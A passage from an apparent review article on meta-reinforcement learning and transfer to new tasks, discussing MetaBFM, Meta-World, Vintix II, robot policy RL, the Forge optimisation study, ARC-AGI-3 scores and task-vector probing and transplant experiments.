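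The experiment shows less about inferring the environment. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a prediction of the next state would improve if the predictor were told the hidden wind. In the paper's gridworld, the improvement was 0.871 averaged evenly over positions, but only 0.077 at the positions that a randomly moving agent reached. Walls blocked the wind in some places, and elsewhere the agent's position already revealed which way it had drifted. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps raised the improvement from 0.077 to 0.723.

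Randomising the wind therefore doesn't prove that an agent had to infer it. The Wind task of Grigsby and colleagues has no walls, but the agent can calculate the wind after a single step by subtracting its action from its actual movement. The hard part is finding the goal. The ColorGrid and humanoid experiments are better evidence about new dynamics because they compared agents with and without a context.

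### The walker: one training reward, 10,000 bodies

In another experiment, Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on 10,000 variations of its body, joints and motors, and of the ground's friction. The only task reward was for walking forwards. They then tested it on unseen bodies with six rewards.

| Test reward | Relation to training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | The training reward | Reward-following performs like meta-RL, and reward inference is noticeably weaker |
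| Stand, run | Close relatives | Reward-following again performs like meta-RL |
| Walk backwards, crouch, walk while crouching | Behaviour that the training reward never encouraged | Meta-RL does not follow the new reward, while reward inference improves well beyond the two episodes of a training trial |

Here the objective and the environment are both new, and the objectives differ more from the training objectives than they do in Wind. If a meta-RL agent has been rewarded only for walking, nothing has taught it that rewards can be given for anything else. MetaBFM practiced other movements by exploring and by training on many randomly drawn objectives.

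When the task is walking backwards, a walker that stands still at the required height earns half the speed reward, so a score of 500 out of 1,000 could mean no backward movement. The better mode also differs between rows, so a user who doesn't know whether an objective is close to the training reward would not know which mode to choose. Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need validation tasks or a rule for setting $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

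### Meta-World: success at reaching, failure at manipulation

The hardest test used the 45 training tasks of Meta-World's ML-45 setting, with 100 goal positions each. The agent could not see the goal position. Its training began with recorded behaviour from an earlier meta-RL run to save computation. In reward-following mode, MetaBFM did about as well as meta-RL on the training tasks. In exploration mode, its gripper reached new parts of the table in each episode.

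On the five held-out manipulation tasks, the method failed in both reward-following and reward-inference modes. The researchers also varied how widely reward inference samples values of $z$. On the training tasks, wider sampling worsened performance in the second episode but produced steady improvement through 25 episodes. On the held-out tasks, success stayed near zero at every sampling width.

The agent then had to move the gripper to a hidden point, another unseen objective, in all 50 environments, including the five held-out ones. The reward is 0 at a distance of 1.2 metres or more, rises steadily as the gripper gets closer, and jumps to 20 within 5 centimetres. Reward inference kept improving well beyond the two episodes of a training trial, while the exploration and reward-following modes stayed near chance.

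The test's design limits what this success shows. The researchers placed the targets near points that the gripper had reached while exploring the same environment, to keep the required behaviour within the BFM's training experience. They also adapted the reward from Meta-World's reaching task. The Meta-World results come from a single training run, whereas the other MetaBFM experiments used at least three.

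### New objectives and new skills

The contrast between the two Meta-World tests is easier to interpret if the loss on a new task has two parts. Let $G^*$ be the best possible return, $G_z$ the return of the policy selected by $z$, and $\hat{z}$ the agent's estimate. Then

$$G^* - G_{\hat{z}} = \big(G^* - \max_z G_z\big) + \big(\max_z G_z - G_{\hat{z}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the skill gap, which remains even if the agent chooses the best policy it has. The second is the inference gap, the loss from choosing a worse one. While the network's weights stay fixed, further rewards can reduce only the inference gap. Suppose the best possible return is 100, the agent's best policy earns 30, and its current choice earns 10. Perfect inference would add 20, leaving a skill gap of 70.

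In the reaching test, the choice of targets made the skill gap small, and performance rose as the agent gathered rewards. Crouching and the missing quadrant in Wind seem to be similar cases, in that the agent could already produce behaviour that training never rewarded. MetaBFM is good evidence that an agent can find such behaviour from rewards alone, even in an environment it has not seen.

The five manipulation tasks probably have a large skill gap. Moving a gripper around a table gives little practice at making a new sequence of contacts with an object. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because other explanations also fit. The learned features may be unable to express the new reward, or the context may misrepresent how an unfamiliar object moves. The reaching test can't rule out a faulty context, since the gripper can reach a point without moving any object.

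A direct search over $z$ would narrow down the cause of failure on a held-out task. If some $z$ solved the task, the model would already have the skill, and the failure would come from inferring the objective incorrectly. If no $z$ solved it, the agent would need further training.

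## Transfer to new kinds of task and the effect of training diversity

MetaBFM failed on five new kinds of manipulation task after training on 45 others. One possible remedy is to train on more tasks, or more varied ones, until hardly any task is really new to the agent. Researchers have tried this with robot arms, building controls and language models. More variety has often helped with variations of the training tasks, but much less with new kinds of task.

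### The Meta-World benchmark

Meta-World has one simulated robot arm and 50 kinds of tabletop task, such as closing a drawer, pulling a lever or putting a peg into a hole. An action consists of four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close it. An observation consists of 39 numbers, which give the gripper's position and how far open it is, the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same measurements from the previous step, and the position of the goal. The meta-RL settings hide the goal position by replacing it with zeros. The observation does not include the objects' identities, so a drawer handle and a door lock are each represented only by a position and an orientation.

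| Setting | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ML-1 | One kind of task with 50 positions for the object and goal | The same kind of task with 50 other positions |
| ML-10 | 10 kinds of task, each with many positions | 5 other kinds of task |
| ML-45 | 45 kinds of task, each with many positions | 5 other kinds of task |

ML-1 tests parametric variation, while ML-10 and ML-45 test new kinds of task. Yu and colleagues also varied object positions in ML-10 and ML-45, because an agent could otherwise memorise that an object in one place is a door and an object in another is a drawer. They chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks in structure, which makes the test easier than one with arbitrary new tasks.

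Their own experiments gave these success rates:

| Method | ML-10: training tasks | ML-10: new tasks | ML-45: training tasks | ML-45: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

The figures average the highest success rates each run reached, so they somewhat overstate performance. RL² learned the training tasks far better than MAML but did about equally well on new ones, so doing better on the training tasks was evidently not enough to improve transfer. The averages also obscure differences between tasks. With only five test tasks, an agent that solves one completely and fails the other four scores 20%.

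### Reward versions and the number of training tasks

For several years, researchers unknowingly compared Meta-World scores that came from different reward functions. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) traces the problem to an undocumented change. The original rewards, V1, were adapted from a single pick-and-place reward and reach about 1,200 per step in that task, whereas the later rewards, V2, stay between 0 and 10 in every task.

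Mixing V1 and V2 scores changed which methods seemed best. One published comparison of multi-task agents on ten tasks listed MOORE at 88.7% and an older method, Soft Modularization, at 71.8%, but the first score came from V2 and the second from V1. When McLean and colleagues ran both methods on V2, MOORE scored 83.2% and Soft Modularization 84.9%.

They also tested MAML and RL² on the held-out tasks of ML-10 and ML-45, with ten practice episodes per task. MAML performed about equally well with V1 and V2 rewards. RL² roughly matched it with V2 but did much worse with V1, probably because RL² receives the raw reward as an input at every step. MAML uses rewards only to calculate its gradient steps, after a correction that keeps the rewards to a moderate size. This supports the earlier warning that the scale of the rewards can impair an agent's performance even if the objective stays the same.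 Each agent had the same reward version in training and testing, so the results do not show the effect of changing the scale between the two.

McLean and colleagues added an intermediate setting with 25 training tasks and found that, surprisingly, MAML's success on held-out tasks was about the same with 10, 25 or 45. This is evidence against the view that more training tasks automatically improve transfer, but it has limits. ML-10 and ML-45 hold out different tasks, so they differ in more than the number of training tasks. MAML also learns its training tasks poorly, and an agent can hardly benefit from the variety of tasks it hasn't learned. A multi-task agent got worse as the number of tasks rose, which the researchers attribute to its network being too small.

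The individual tasks are not too hard. According to McLean and colleagues, an ordinary RL algorithm trained on one task at a time with V2 rewards reaches a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the 50. It is harder to learn many tasks together and to transfer to new ones.

### From the Adaptive Agent to Vintix II

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent of 2023 learned from far more tasks than Meta-World contains. It trained in a simulated 3D world where software generates tasks by combining goals, rules and layouts. After training, it could work out unseen tasks in this world within a few attempts, about as quickly as people. Hoppmann and Scholz place it last in the line of memory-based agents that began with RL². They discuss two techniques that helped it scale: an automated curriculum, which selects training tasks of suitable difficulty, and distillation, in which a new network first learns to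 imitate a trained one. Its test tasks combined the same sorts of rules and goals as its training tasks, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer to new combinations than to new kinds of task.

A more recent agent, Vintix II, covers ten domains that have much less in common, including robot arms, humanoids, driving, heating systems and industrial control. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained the agent on 209 tasks and held out 46. It is a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million parameters, trained to copy expert actions using more than 700 million recorded steps.

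The original version chose from a short list of actions, but controlling robot joints requires continuous ones. A network that predicts the average action can then fail badly. If the best action is −1 in half of the tasks that fit the evidence and +1 in the other half, the average is 0, which may work in none of them. Vintix II uses flow matching instead. In training, it mixes a random vector $x_0$ with the expert's action $a^\star$ to get $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^\star$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the network learns to predict the direction $a^\star - x_0$. At test time, it starts from a new random vector and follows the predicted directions until $t = 1$. In the example, it would end near −1 about half the time and near +1 the other half, as posterior sampling requires.

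The held-out tasks differ from the training tasks in widely varying ways. In the table, a score of 0 matches a random policy and a score of 1 matches the expert. The agent had no demonstrations and started with an empty memory.

| Domain | What is new in the held-out tasks | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo robots | Gravity and viscosity | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Industrial control | A setting that changes the dynamics, at 80 to 100 after training at 0 to 75 | 1.0 on all five |
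| MetaDrive, simulated driving | Road maps | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| CityLearn, energy management | The last two months of the year | 0.8 on all four |
| SinerGym, heating and cooling | Mixed weather, after hot and cool weather | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| ControlGym, control of physical systems | The system under control | 1.0, 1.0 and −4.5 |
| Kinetix, a 2D physics world | Objects, goals and dynamics | 0.0 to 1.0 |
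| HumEnv, a simulated humanoid | Only the reward | 0.0, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Meta-World ML-45 | Kind of task | 0.0 to 0.6 |
| Bi-DexHands, a pair of robot hands | Kind of task | −1.3 to 0.3 |

The held-out tasks in the last nine rows add up to 46, so the altered MuJoCo robots seem to be additional. One Bi-DexHands task has no score in the table because its inputs did not fit the network, and Polubarov and colleagues counted it as 0.

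In the first five rows, the environment changes but the objective stays much the same. The agent usually does well in these cases, and in industrial control it does well even outside its training range. It does much worse when the objective or the kind of task is new. An overall average would mix these cases, so it would be a poor measure of performance on new objectives.

HumEnv is the most direct test of transfer to a new objective, because the humanoid and its dynamics stay the same. The agent was tested on holding a T-pose, rotating its body and doing the splits, and it did none of them well. These poor scores reflect weak training as well as weak transfer, since the agent also scored 0.3 or less on six of its twelve training objectives. The results also list the rotation task under both training and testing, so it may not have been new.

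Polubarov and colleagues summarise each domain by its interquartile mean, which hides some failures. On ControlGym, the agent scored 100% with demonstrations and about the same without them, even though without them it did far worse than a random policy on one of the three held-out tasks.

### What demonstrations add

Polubarov and colleagues also gave the agent 2,500 steps of expert behaviour, with rewards, before it started. In Meta-World this is 25 complete demonstrations.

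| Held-out Meta-World task | No demonstrations | 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Lock a door | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlock a door | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Insert the gripper into a hole | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Pick an object out of a bin | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Close a box | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The demonstrations help to show whether the agent failed because it lacked a skill or because it could not infer the objective. The agent inserted the gripper into the hole after it was given demonstrations, so it had the skill but could not discover the objective from rewards alone. With the bin and the box, it failed even with demonstrations. It probably lacked the skill, although it may also have misread the demonstrations.

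Something similar happened with familiar kinds of task. The 45 training tasks had new goal positions at test time, so they tested parametric variation, as ML-1 does. Without demonstrations, the agent's summary score was 85%, far above its results on new kinds of task. But it scored 0.0 on five of the 45, including pushing a coffee cup and inserting a peg, and demonstrations raised all five to 1.0. So even in familiar tasks, the agent sometimes had the skill but could not find the goal. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's exploration at test time remains limited. This limitation is consistent with the method, which trains the network to copy experts that do not need to search for the objective.

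In eight of the ten domains, the agent did about as well without demonstrations as with them. In some of these, it was already close to the expert, so there was little to gain. In HumEnv it did badly either way, which suggests that the humanoid had not learned the movements it needed. The score on one held-out Kinetix task, thrustblock, stayed at 0.0 with demonstrations.

### Does ML-45 give an agent enough information?

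Polubarov and colleagues cite Anand and colleagues (2021) and Grigsby and colleagues (2024), who argue that agents cannot realistically adapt to ML-45's held-out tasks without additional information. For example, when a held-out task involves a lock, which no training task did, the agent sees the coordinates of an unnamed object. It may have no reason to try turning the object rather than pushing or lifting it, and a person given the same numbers might not do much better.

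The scores with demonstrations support this objection for three of the five tasks, where the agent needed only extra information, but not for the bin and box tasks. The V2 rewards also provide some information because they rise as the robot makes progress, for example when it grasps an object, so an agent that explored well could follow them towards the goal.

A low score on ML-45 is therefore weak evidence that an agent has failed to learn how to adapt, because it may not have had a fair chance to identify the task. But a low score is not evidence of successful transfer either. A household robot may also face an unfamiliar, unlabeled mechanism, and it would need either better exploration or someone to tell it what to do.

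### Robot policies: new scenes and new objects

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction that specifies the task, such as "pick up the knife", and output the robot's movements. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) used RL in simulation to improve one such model, π0.5. They wanted to know whether practice on some tasks would also help with others. The policy does not adapt during the test, so this is multi-task training and not meta-RL.

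All the tasks in the main experiments involve picking up one object in one household scene. The training sets grew from one task to 144, as combinations of 12 objects with 12 scenes each. Before RL, π0.5 succeeded at about 30% of the training tasks. It then practised in ten rounds of 20 attempts per task. The study compares three ways of learning from these attempts:

- **Filtered fine-tuning** keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them.
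- **Best-of-N** leaves the policy unchanged and trains a critic to rate actions. At test time, the policy proposes 32 movements and the robot carries out the one that the critic rates highest.
- **OGPO** also trains a critic, but uses it to change the policy so that it produces actions with higher ratings.

The critic can learn from failed attempts too, which filtered fine-tuning throws away.

Choosing among proposals can help so much because only one of them has to be good. Suppose one in ten of the policy's proposals is a good grasp and the proposals are independent. The chance that at least one of 32 is good is $1 - 0.9^{32} \approx 0.97$. If the critic can recognise a good grasp, the robot will nearly always make one, without any change to the policy. But even a perfect critic cannot help if the policy never proposes a good grasp.

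All three methods improved the policy on its training tasks, with OGPO the best and filtered fine-tuning the worst. Transfer to unseen tasks depended heavily on the number of training tasks. After training on a single task, the policy did worse than the original on unseen objects and at best slightly better in unseen scenes. With more training tasks, the two critic-based methods gained up to 58 percentage points over the original policy in new scenes with familiar objects, and up to 39 points with new objects. Filtered fine-tuning transferred much less well. In a test with 64 training tasks, it left the policy 10.6 points worse than the original on unseen objects.

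That loss was smaller, 2.2 points, when Korniak and colleagues fine-tuned only the part of the model that generates movements. But this version also learned less, scoring more than 12 points below full fine-tuning on the training tasks and in new scenes.

### Which kind of diversity helps

Korniak and colleagues varied scenes and objects one at a time to separate their effects. In one set of experiments, the robot practised with a single object in up to 16 scenes. In the other, it practised with up to eight objects, each in one scene.

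With eight training tasks in both cases, Best-of-N did 6.6 points better in unseen scenes after training in varied scenes, and 9.4 points better on unseen objects after training with varied objects. With OGPO, training with varied objects eventually improved on the original policy in both tests, while training in varied scenes barely improved on it for unseen objects, even with 16 scenes. Best-of-N at first fell below the original policy on unseen objects but recovered as the number of training scenes grew, while filtered fine-tuning did not recover.

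A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often requires a different grasp. The number of training tasks is therefore a poor measure of diversity. For example, sixteen kitchens with the same box give the robot less practice at new grasps than one kitchen with eight different objects.

Results for individual objects support this explanation. OGPO got much better at picking up forks and knives when the training set grew from one task to four, adding a spatula that needs a similar grasp. Best-of-N improved on atomizers (from 29% to 42%) and wine bottles (from 24% to 44%) when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks, adding soap dispensers and salt shakers. But OGPO succeeded on the wine bottle only 12% of the time with 144 tasks, far below the original policy. Changing the policy, which Best-of-N does not do, can thus damage skills that the training tasks do not use.

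Picking up a knife after practising with ladles and spatulas is a new but similar objective. The reward formula differs only in the object, the instruction names the target, and π0.5 could already do part of the task. Korniak and colleagues also tested Best-of-N and filtered fine-tuning on LIBERO, a benchmark whose tasks often differ completely in layout, movements and goals. With up to 64 training tasks, neither method improved success on unseen tasks. Best-of-N did slightly worse than the original policy, and filtered fine-tuning did much worse.

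Training on many more tasks might produce transfer on LIBERO too. The existing results support the narrower conclusion that RL on varied tasks can make a robot much more reliable at related tasks it can already do some of the time. All of these experiments were in simulation, so the size of the gains on real robots is unknown.

### Language models trained on optimisation problems

Language models can also be used to test transfer, since a single model can attempt maths, logic puzzles and science questions. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on ten kinds of optimisation problem, including finding a short route through many cities, packing a knapsack and scheduling meetings. All ten are NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly, but a computer can easily check whether a proposed solution obeys the rules.

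The reward depends on the quality of the solution. A correctly formatted answer earns 1 and an incorrectly formatted one loses 1. A valid solution then earns a quality score, and an invalid one loses 1.5. For a route, the quality score is the length found by a standard approximate method divided by the length of the model's route. If these lengths are 100 km and 125 km, the score is 0.8 and the total reward is 1.8. A correctly formatted route that misses a city gets a total of −0.5.

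On new problems of the same ten kinds, the share of valid solutions rose from 29.6% to 93.1%. Many of these problems were larger than those in training. The route problem, for example, had 45 to 55 cities, compared with at most 45 in training. The model had therefore learned to handle changes in a problem's parameters well, including some beyond its training range. Its solutions were still mediocre, with an average quality of 46.6% when invalid solutions count as zero.

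The effect on other kinds of task was much smaller:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ten optimisation tasks | Maths only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench (logic) | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 30.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 31.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 33.3 | 37.4 | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 79.3 |
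| Average | 50.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 54.2 |

The average rose by 3.2 points, and about two thirds of that came from science and instruction-following. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its 4.1-point gain is eight more correct answers and could easily be partly chance. Training on maths alone improved instruction-following even more, so the instruction-following gain probably has little to do with optimisation. Both kinds of training may simply have taught the model to stick to a required format.

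Li and colleagues conclude that task variety helps generalisation more than data quantity does, but the benefit of variety in their experiments is small. Adding the ten optimisation tasks to the maths training raised the average by just 0.3 points, from 53.9 to 54.2. The form of the reward made more difference. When any valid solution earned the reward, regardless of quality, the average on the five benchmarks was 51.1, 2.5 points lower than with the quality score.

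Results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, show how unstable scores on individual benchmarks can be. Its average rose from 53.8 to 58.4 with the full training method, and to 57.3 with a simpler method that apparently shuffled the problems instead of ordering them by difficulty. Despite the similar averages, the full method scored 10.4 points higher than the simpler one on OlympiadBench and 8.8 points lower on GPQA Diamond. With differences this large, an average gain of three points needs to be confirmed by repeated training runs before anyone can rely on it.

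Supervised fine-tuning gave the clearest negative result. Li and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a larger model's solutions to the optimisation problems. It got better at those problems, with 56.8% valid solutions, but its average on the other benchmarks fell by 12 points to 38.4. They think imitation taught the model fixed patterns, while RL made it explore. The larger model's style of reasoning may also have contributed, because imitation, unlike RL, forces a small model to write in a style different from its own.

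Other studies also suggest that RL does less damage than imitation. Korniak and colleagues cite Chu and colleagues (2025), who found that language models generalised better to unseen variants of a task after RL than after supervised fine-tuning, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), who found that RL preserved more of a model's earlier abilities. Preserving old abilities is useful, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because a model can keep its score on an unrelated benchmark without applying anything it learned in training.

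The evidence that variety helps is stronger when the number of tasks is much larger. Korniak and colleagues also cite earlier work on supervised training with written instructions, in which performance on held-out tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. Each doubling therefore adds about the same amount, so going from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 helps only about as much as going from 10 to 20. Forge's ten tasks may be too few for a large effect.

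### ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests agents on small turn-based grid games in which both the environment and the objective are new. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win. The score takes into account how many actions the agent needs compared with people.

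When the benchmark came out, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%, as the foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. By November 2026, the scores were very different. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives these figures in two reviews of new models, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" and "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka":

| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up adapted for OpenAI's models |
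|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | Under 1% | – |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | – |

ARC Prize verified the perfect score. Results from the two set-ups should stay separate, because switching set-ups raised the same model's score by almost 30 points. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about nine points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra.

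These scores show that language-model agents can now discover and pursue objectives that nobody has explained to them. This is a much stronger result than Forge's small gains, and it makes general scepticism about transfer to new objectives hard to defend. But the scores do not show how the models acquired this ability.

The models may have learned to adapt, as a meta-RL agent does. If a developer uses RL to train a model on many interactive tasks whose rules it has to work out, the training resembles RL² because the weights change between tasks and the model's context acts as its memory within a task. Alternatively, broad pre-training may have already covered most of what the games require. A model that has read about thousands of games may recognise a key, a door or a maze and guess the goal before gathering much evidence. Developers can also train models on the benchmark's public games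 or make similar ones, which would turn some of the hidden games into variations of training tasks.

The rise from March to November does not separate these explanations, because the models probably differ in pre-training, RL and size. Hoppmann and Scholz make the related point that large models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to build in through special training, and that it is hard to judge whether this counts as genuine meta-learning. A controlled experiment would train copies of one pre-trained model on different sets of interactive tasks and compare them on games unlike any in those sets.

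## How to tell whether a learned task representation transfers

An agent may succeed at a new objective because it has inferred the objective, or because a behavior it had already learned happens to work. Success rates alone often cannot separate these explanations, which is one reason the ARC-AGI-3 scores are hard to interpret. Researchers therefore also examine the agent's task representation, the internal vector or memory it uses to distinguish one task from another. Pictures of this representation, which papers often present as evidence that it transfers, support only a much weaker claim.

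### Three claims and the evidence for each

Suppose a robot with a memory has just found square 5 of the five-square corridor empty, so the charging point must be on square 1. A researcher might claim that the robot's memory now differs from that of a robot that found the charging point. A stronger claim is that this difference makes the robot turn round. An even stronger claim is that the memory would guide the robot correctly to a charging point in a place that training never used.

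| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The representation distinguishes tasks | A simple classifier, called a probe, identifies the task from vectors it was not trained on | The policy may ignore the difference |
| The policy uses the representation | Changing the vector changes the behaviour in the predicted way | The policy may respond properly only to vectors that are familiar from training |
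| The representation works for tasks outside training | The agent succeeds at held-out objectives, and fails at them when researchers remove or replace the vector | Success may not extend to objectives that differ more |

Many papers plot task representations with t-SNE, which maps long vectors to points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar ones close together. If the points for each task form a separate cluster, the representation probably distinguishes the tasks. But t-SNE uses only the vectors, not the agent's behavior, so the plot would look the same if the policy ignored the vectors, as PEARL's policy may have done when each image already identified the task. Even if an unseen task forms its own cluster, the policy may still do the wrong thing on that task.

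### Moving a representation into another context

To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers can transplant it:

1. Run the model in a context that reveals task A, and record the vector at one layer and position.
2. Run the model again in a context that gives no information about the task.
3. Overwrite the vector at the matching place with the recorded one, and let the model continue.
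4. Check whether the model now performs task A, and repeat the test with random vectors for comparison.

If the behaviour follows the vector, then the vector contains information about the task that the rest of the network uses.

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, applied this test to three Gemma models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the model several questions with answers, such as words and their antonyms, followed by a new question. They recorded what they call a task vector, the vector at the colon just before the answer, and inserted it at the same point in a prompt with a different question and no examples. In most tasks the model answered as if it had seen the examples, so it uses the task vector.

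With more examples, the model becomes more certain of the task, and a good task vector should reflect this. In 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors from prompts with more examples restored more of the model's accuracy. The other two tasks required the model to count how many of three listed things were colours, or fruits. The model got much better at these with more examples, but even after 32 examples, its task vectors restored less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which it may not compress into one vector. The failure doesn't rule out that the model represents these tasks, since the information may be spread over several positions or layers.

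In the same experiments, a probe could identify the task almost perfectly from nearly every formatting token in the prompt (a token is a short piece of text), including the letter "Q" that opens each question. Differences in vocabulary between tasks could explain part of this, but accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks that shared their vocabulary. Yet transplanting the vectors from these other positions restored almost no accuracy in most tasks. From the probe results alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model keeps a usable task representation throughout the prompt.

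A failed transplant can also mislead. In a small study, *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) identified the task with 100% accuracy from the last token of the examples in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but replacing the vector there never made the model switch tasks at any of the 28 layers. Replacing the vectors at all the example tokens together made the model switch 96% of the time for one pair of similar tasks, but the average over 56 pairs was 16.7%. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because Cheng and Zhang's single-position tests did not include the token just before the answer.

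Cheng and Zhang also found that a small format change could block transfer completely. Vectors from a task that required capital letters had no effect on a task that required capital letters and a full stop. An apparent task representation may therefore partly represent the form of the answer.

Accuracy is a fairly coarse measure of whether a transplant has worked. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes comparing the probabilities of all possible answers with and without the examples. If the right answer has a probability of 0.95 with the examples and 0.4 with the transplanted vector, the model may choose the same answer in both cases even though the vector has restored only part of what the examples provided.

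These results are good evidence that language models use task vectors. We can learn little from them about tasks outside training, because the training data surely contains many examples of antonyms and translations.

### Familiar and unseen tasks can use different parts of a network

Evidence from familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones, even within a single model. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict simple sequences, such as the rolls of a loaded die. Each task was a die with its own probabilities, which the model had to infer from earlier rolls. Three common dice supplied 90% of the training sequences, and the rest came from a varying number of rare dice.

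On sequences from the common dice, the model's internal state $h$ was close to

$$h \approx \mu + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \beta_k \theta_k + \nu$$

where $\mu$ is an average state, $\theta_k$ is the task vector for die $k$, and $\nu$ depends on the latest roll. The weights $\beta_k$ add up to 1, and they closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give to the three dice. When Yan and colleagues set the weights to other values, the predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture of dice, so the model uses these weights.

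The probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, because the sixth follows from the other five, but mixtures of three given dice can vary in only two. Most new dice therefore cannot be described as a mixture of those three, and a model that predicts them well needs to represent them in some other way.

Yan and colleagues looked for this other representation in models trained on many rare tasks. They found a second group of directions in the internal state, almost at right angles to the task vectors, and removed each group in turn. The table shows how much of the benefit of context the model lost after each removal. A loss above 100% means the model predicted worse than it did without any context.

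| Kind of sequence | Task-vector directions removed: common tasks | Task-vector directions removed: unseen tasks | Other directions removed: common tasks | Other directions removed: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls of a loaded die | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbols that depend on the previous symbol | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Points from a linear equation | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random directions instead lowered performance by at most 3%. This is the strongest evidence here about tasks outside training, because it shows both that the model succeeds on them and which part of its internal state this success depends on. A researcher who tested only the common tasks would have studied the wrong part of the network.

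The second group of directions appeared only when training included many different tasks. When Yan and colleagues added tasks but kept the amount of data per task constant, the shift towards general inference did not occur in the range they tested. This suggests that a model learns a general method when it sees too little of each task to memorise it. The unseen tasks were new dice or new equations, not new kinds of problem. Yan and colleagues found a similar geometry in 12 pre-trained language models, but did not test whether it causes the behaviour in those models.

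### Context encoders that identify the wrong thing

In meta-RL, an encoder can distinguish the training tasks perfectly by recognising which policy collected the data, without using the rewards. This is a particular risk in offline meta-RL, where an agent learns only from stored data, because researchers usually collect the data for each task with a separate agent trained on that task. If one simulated ant learned to run north and another east, their movements alone show which dataset a record came from. On a new task, the encoder receives data from the agent's own exploration, and those movements no longer reveal the objective.

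Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning*, use an earlier result to describe the problem. Let $Z$ be the task vector. Divide the recorded data into $X_b$, the states and actions, and $X_t$, the rewards and next states. The information that $Z$ carries about the data then has two parts:

$$I(Z; X_b, X_t) = I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z; X_b)$$

The first part is about how the task responds to an action, which is what the encoder should learn. The second is about which states and actions occur in the data, which depends heavily on the policy that collected it.

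MetaSTAR trains the encoder together with a world model. A transformer reads the record of states, actions and rewards and predicts what comes next, so its internal state has to represent how the task works. A second objective pulls task vectors from the same task together and pushes those from different tasks apart. The policy then learns from stored data and short imagined sequences, with a penalty on actions the data do not support.

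The most direct evidence comes from switching the encoder from stored data to data that the agent collected itself. On a task where the ant must run in a hidden direction, this lowered MetaSTAR's return from 236 to 230. It lowered the return of UNICORN, the strongest older method on stored data, from 210 to 140. But MetaSTAR's return also halved, from 42 to 21, on a task where a simple robot is rewarded only near its goal.

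Qian and colleagues also present t-SNE plots in which MetaSTAR's tasks form tidier clusters than those of other methods. These plots are weak evidence, since MetaSTAR is explicitly trained to produce such clusters. Their mathematical argument is also inconclusive, because it assumes that data from any policy produce similar task vectors for the same task, which is close to what they set out to prove.

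In a separate experiment, agents trained on part of the range of objectives and were tested on the rest. The objectives excluded from training were a quarter-circle of directions for the ant, and speeds below 0.5 or above 2.5 metres per second for a simulated cheetah. The table gives average returns, which are comparable only within a row.

| Objective | MetaSTAR: inside the range | Best other method: inside | MetaSTAR: outside the range | Best other method: outside |
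|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hidden direction | 269 | 200 | 59 | About 0 |
| Cheetah, hidden speed | −53 | −68 | −107 | −110 |
| Cheetah, rewarded only near the right speed | 269 | 240 | 142 | 135 |
| Point robot, rewarded only near the goal | 36 | 17 | 7 | 10 |

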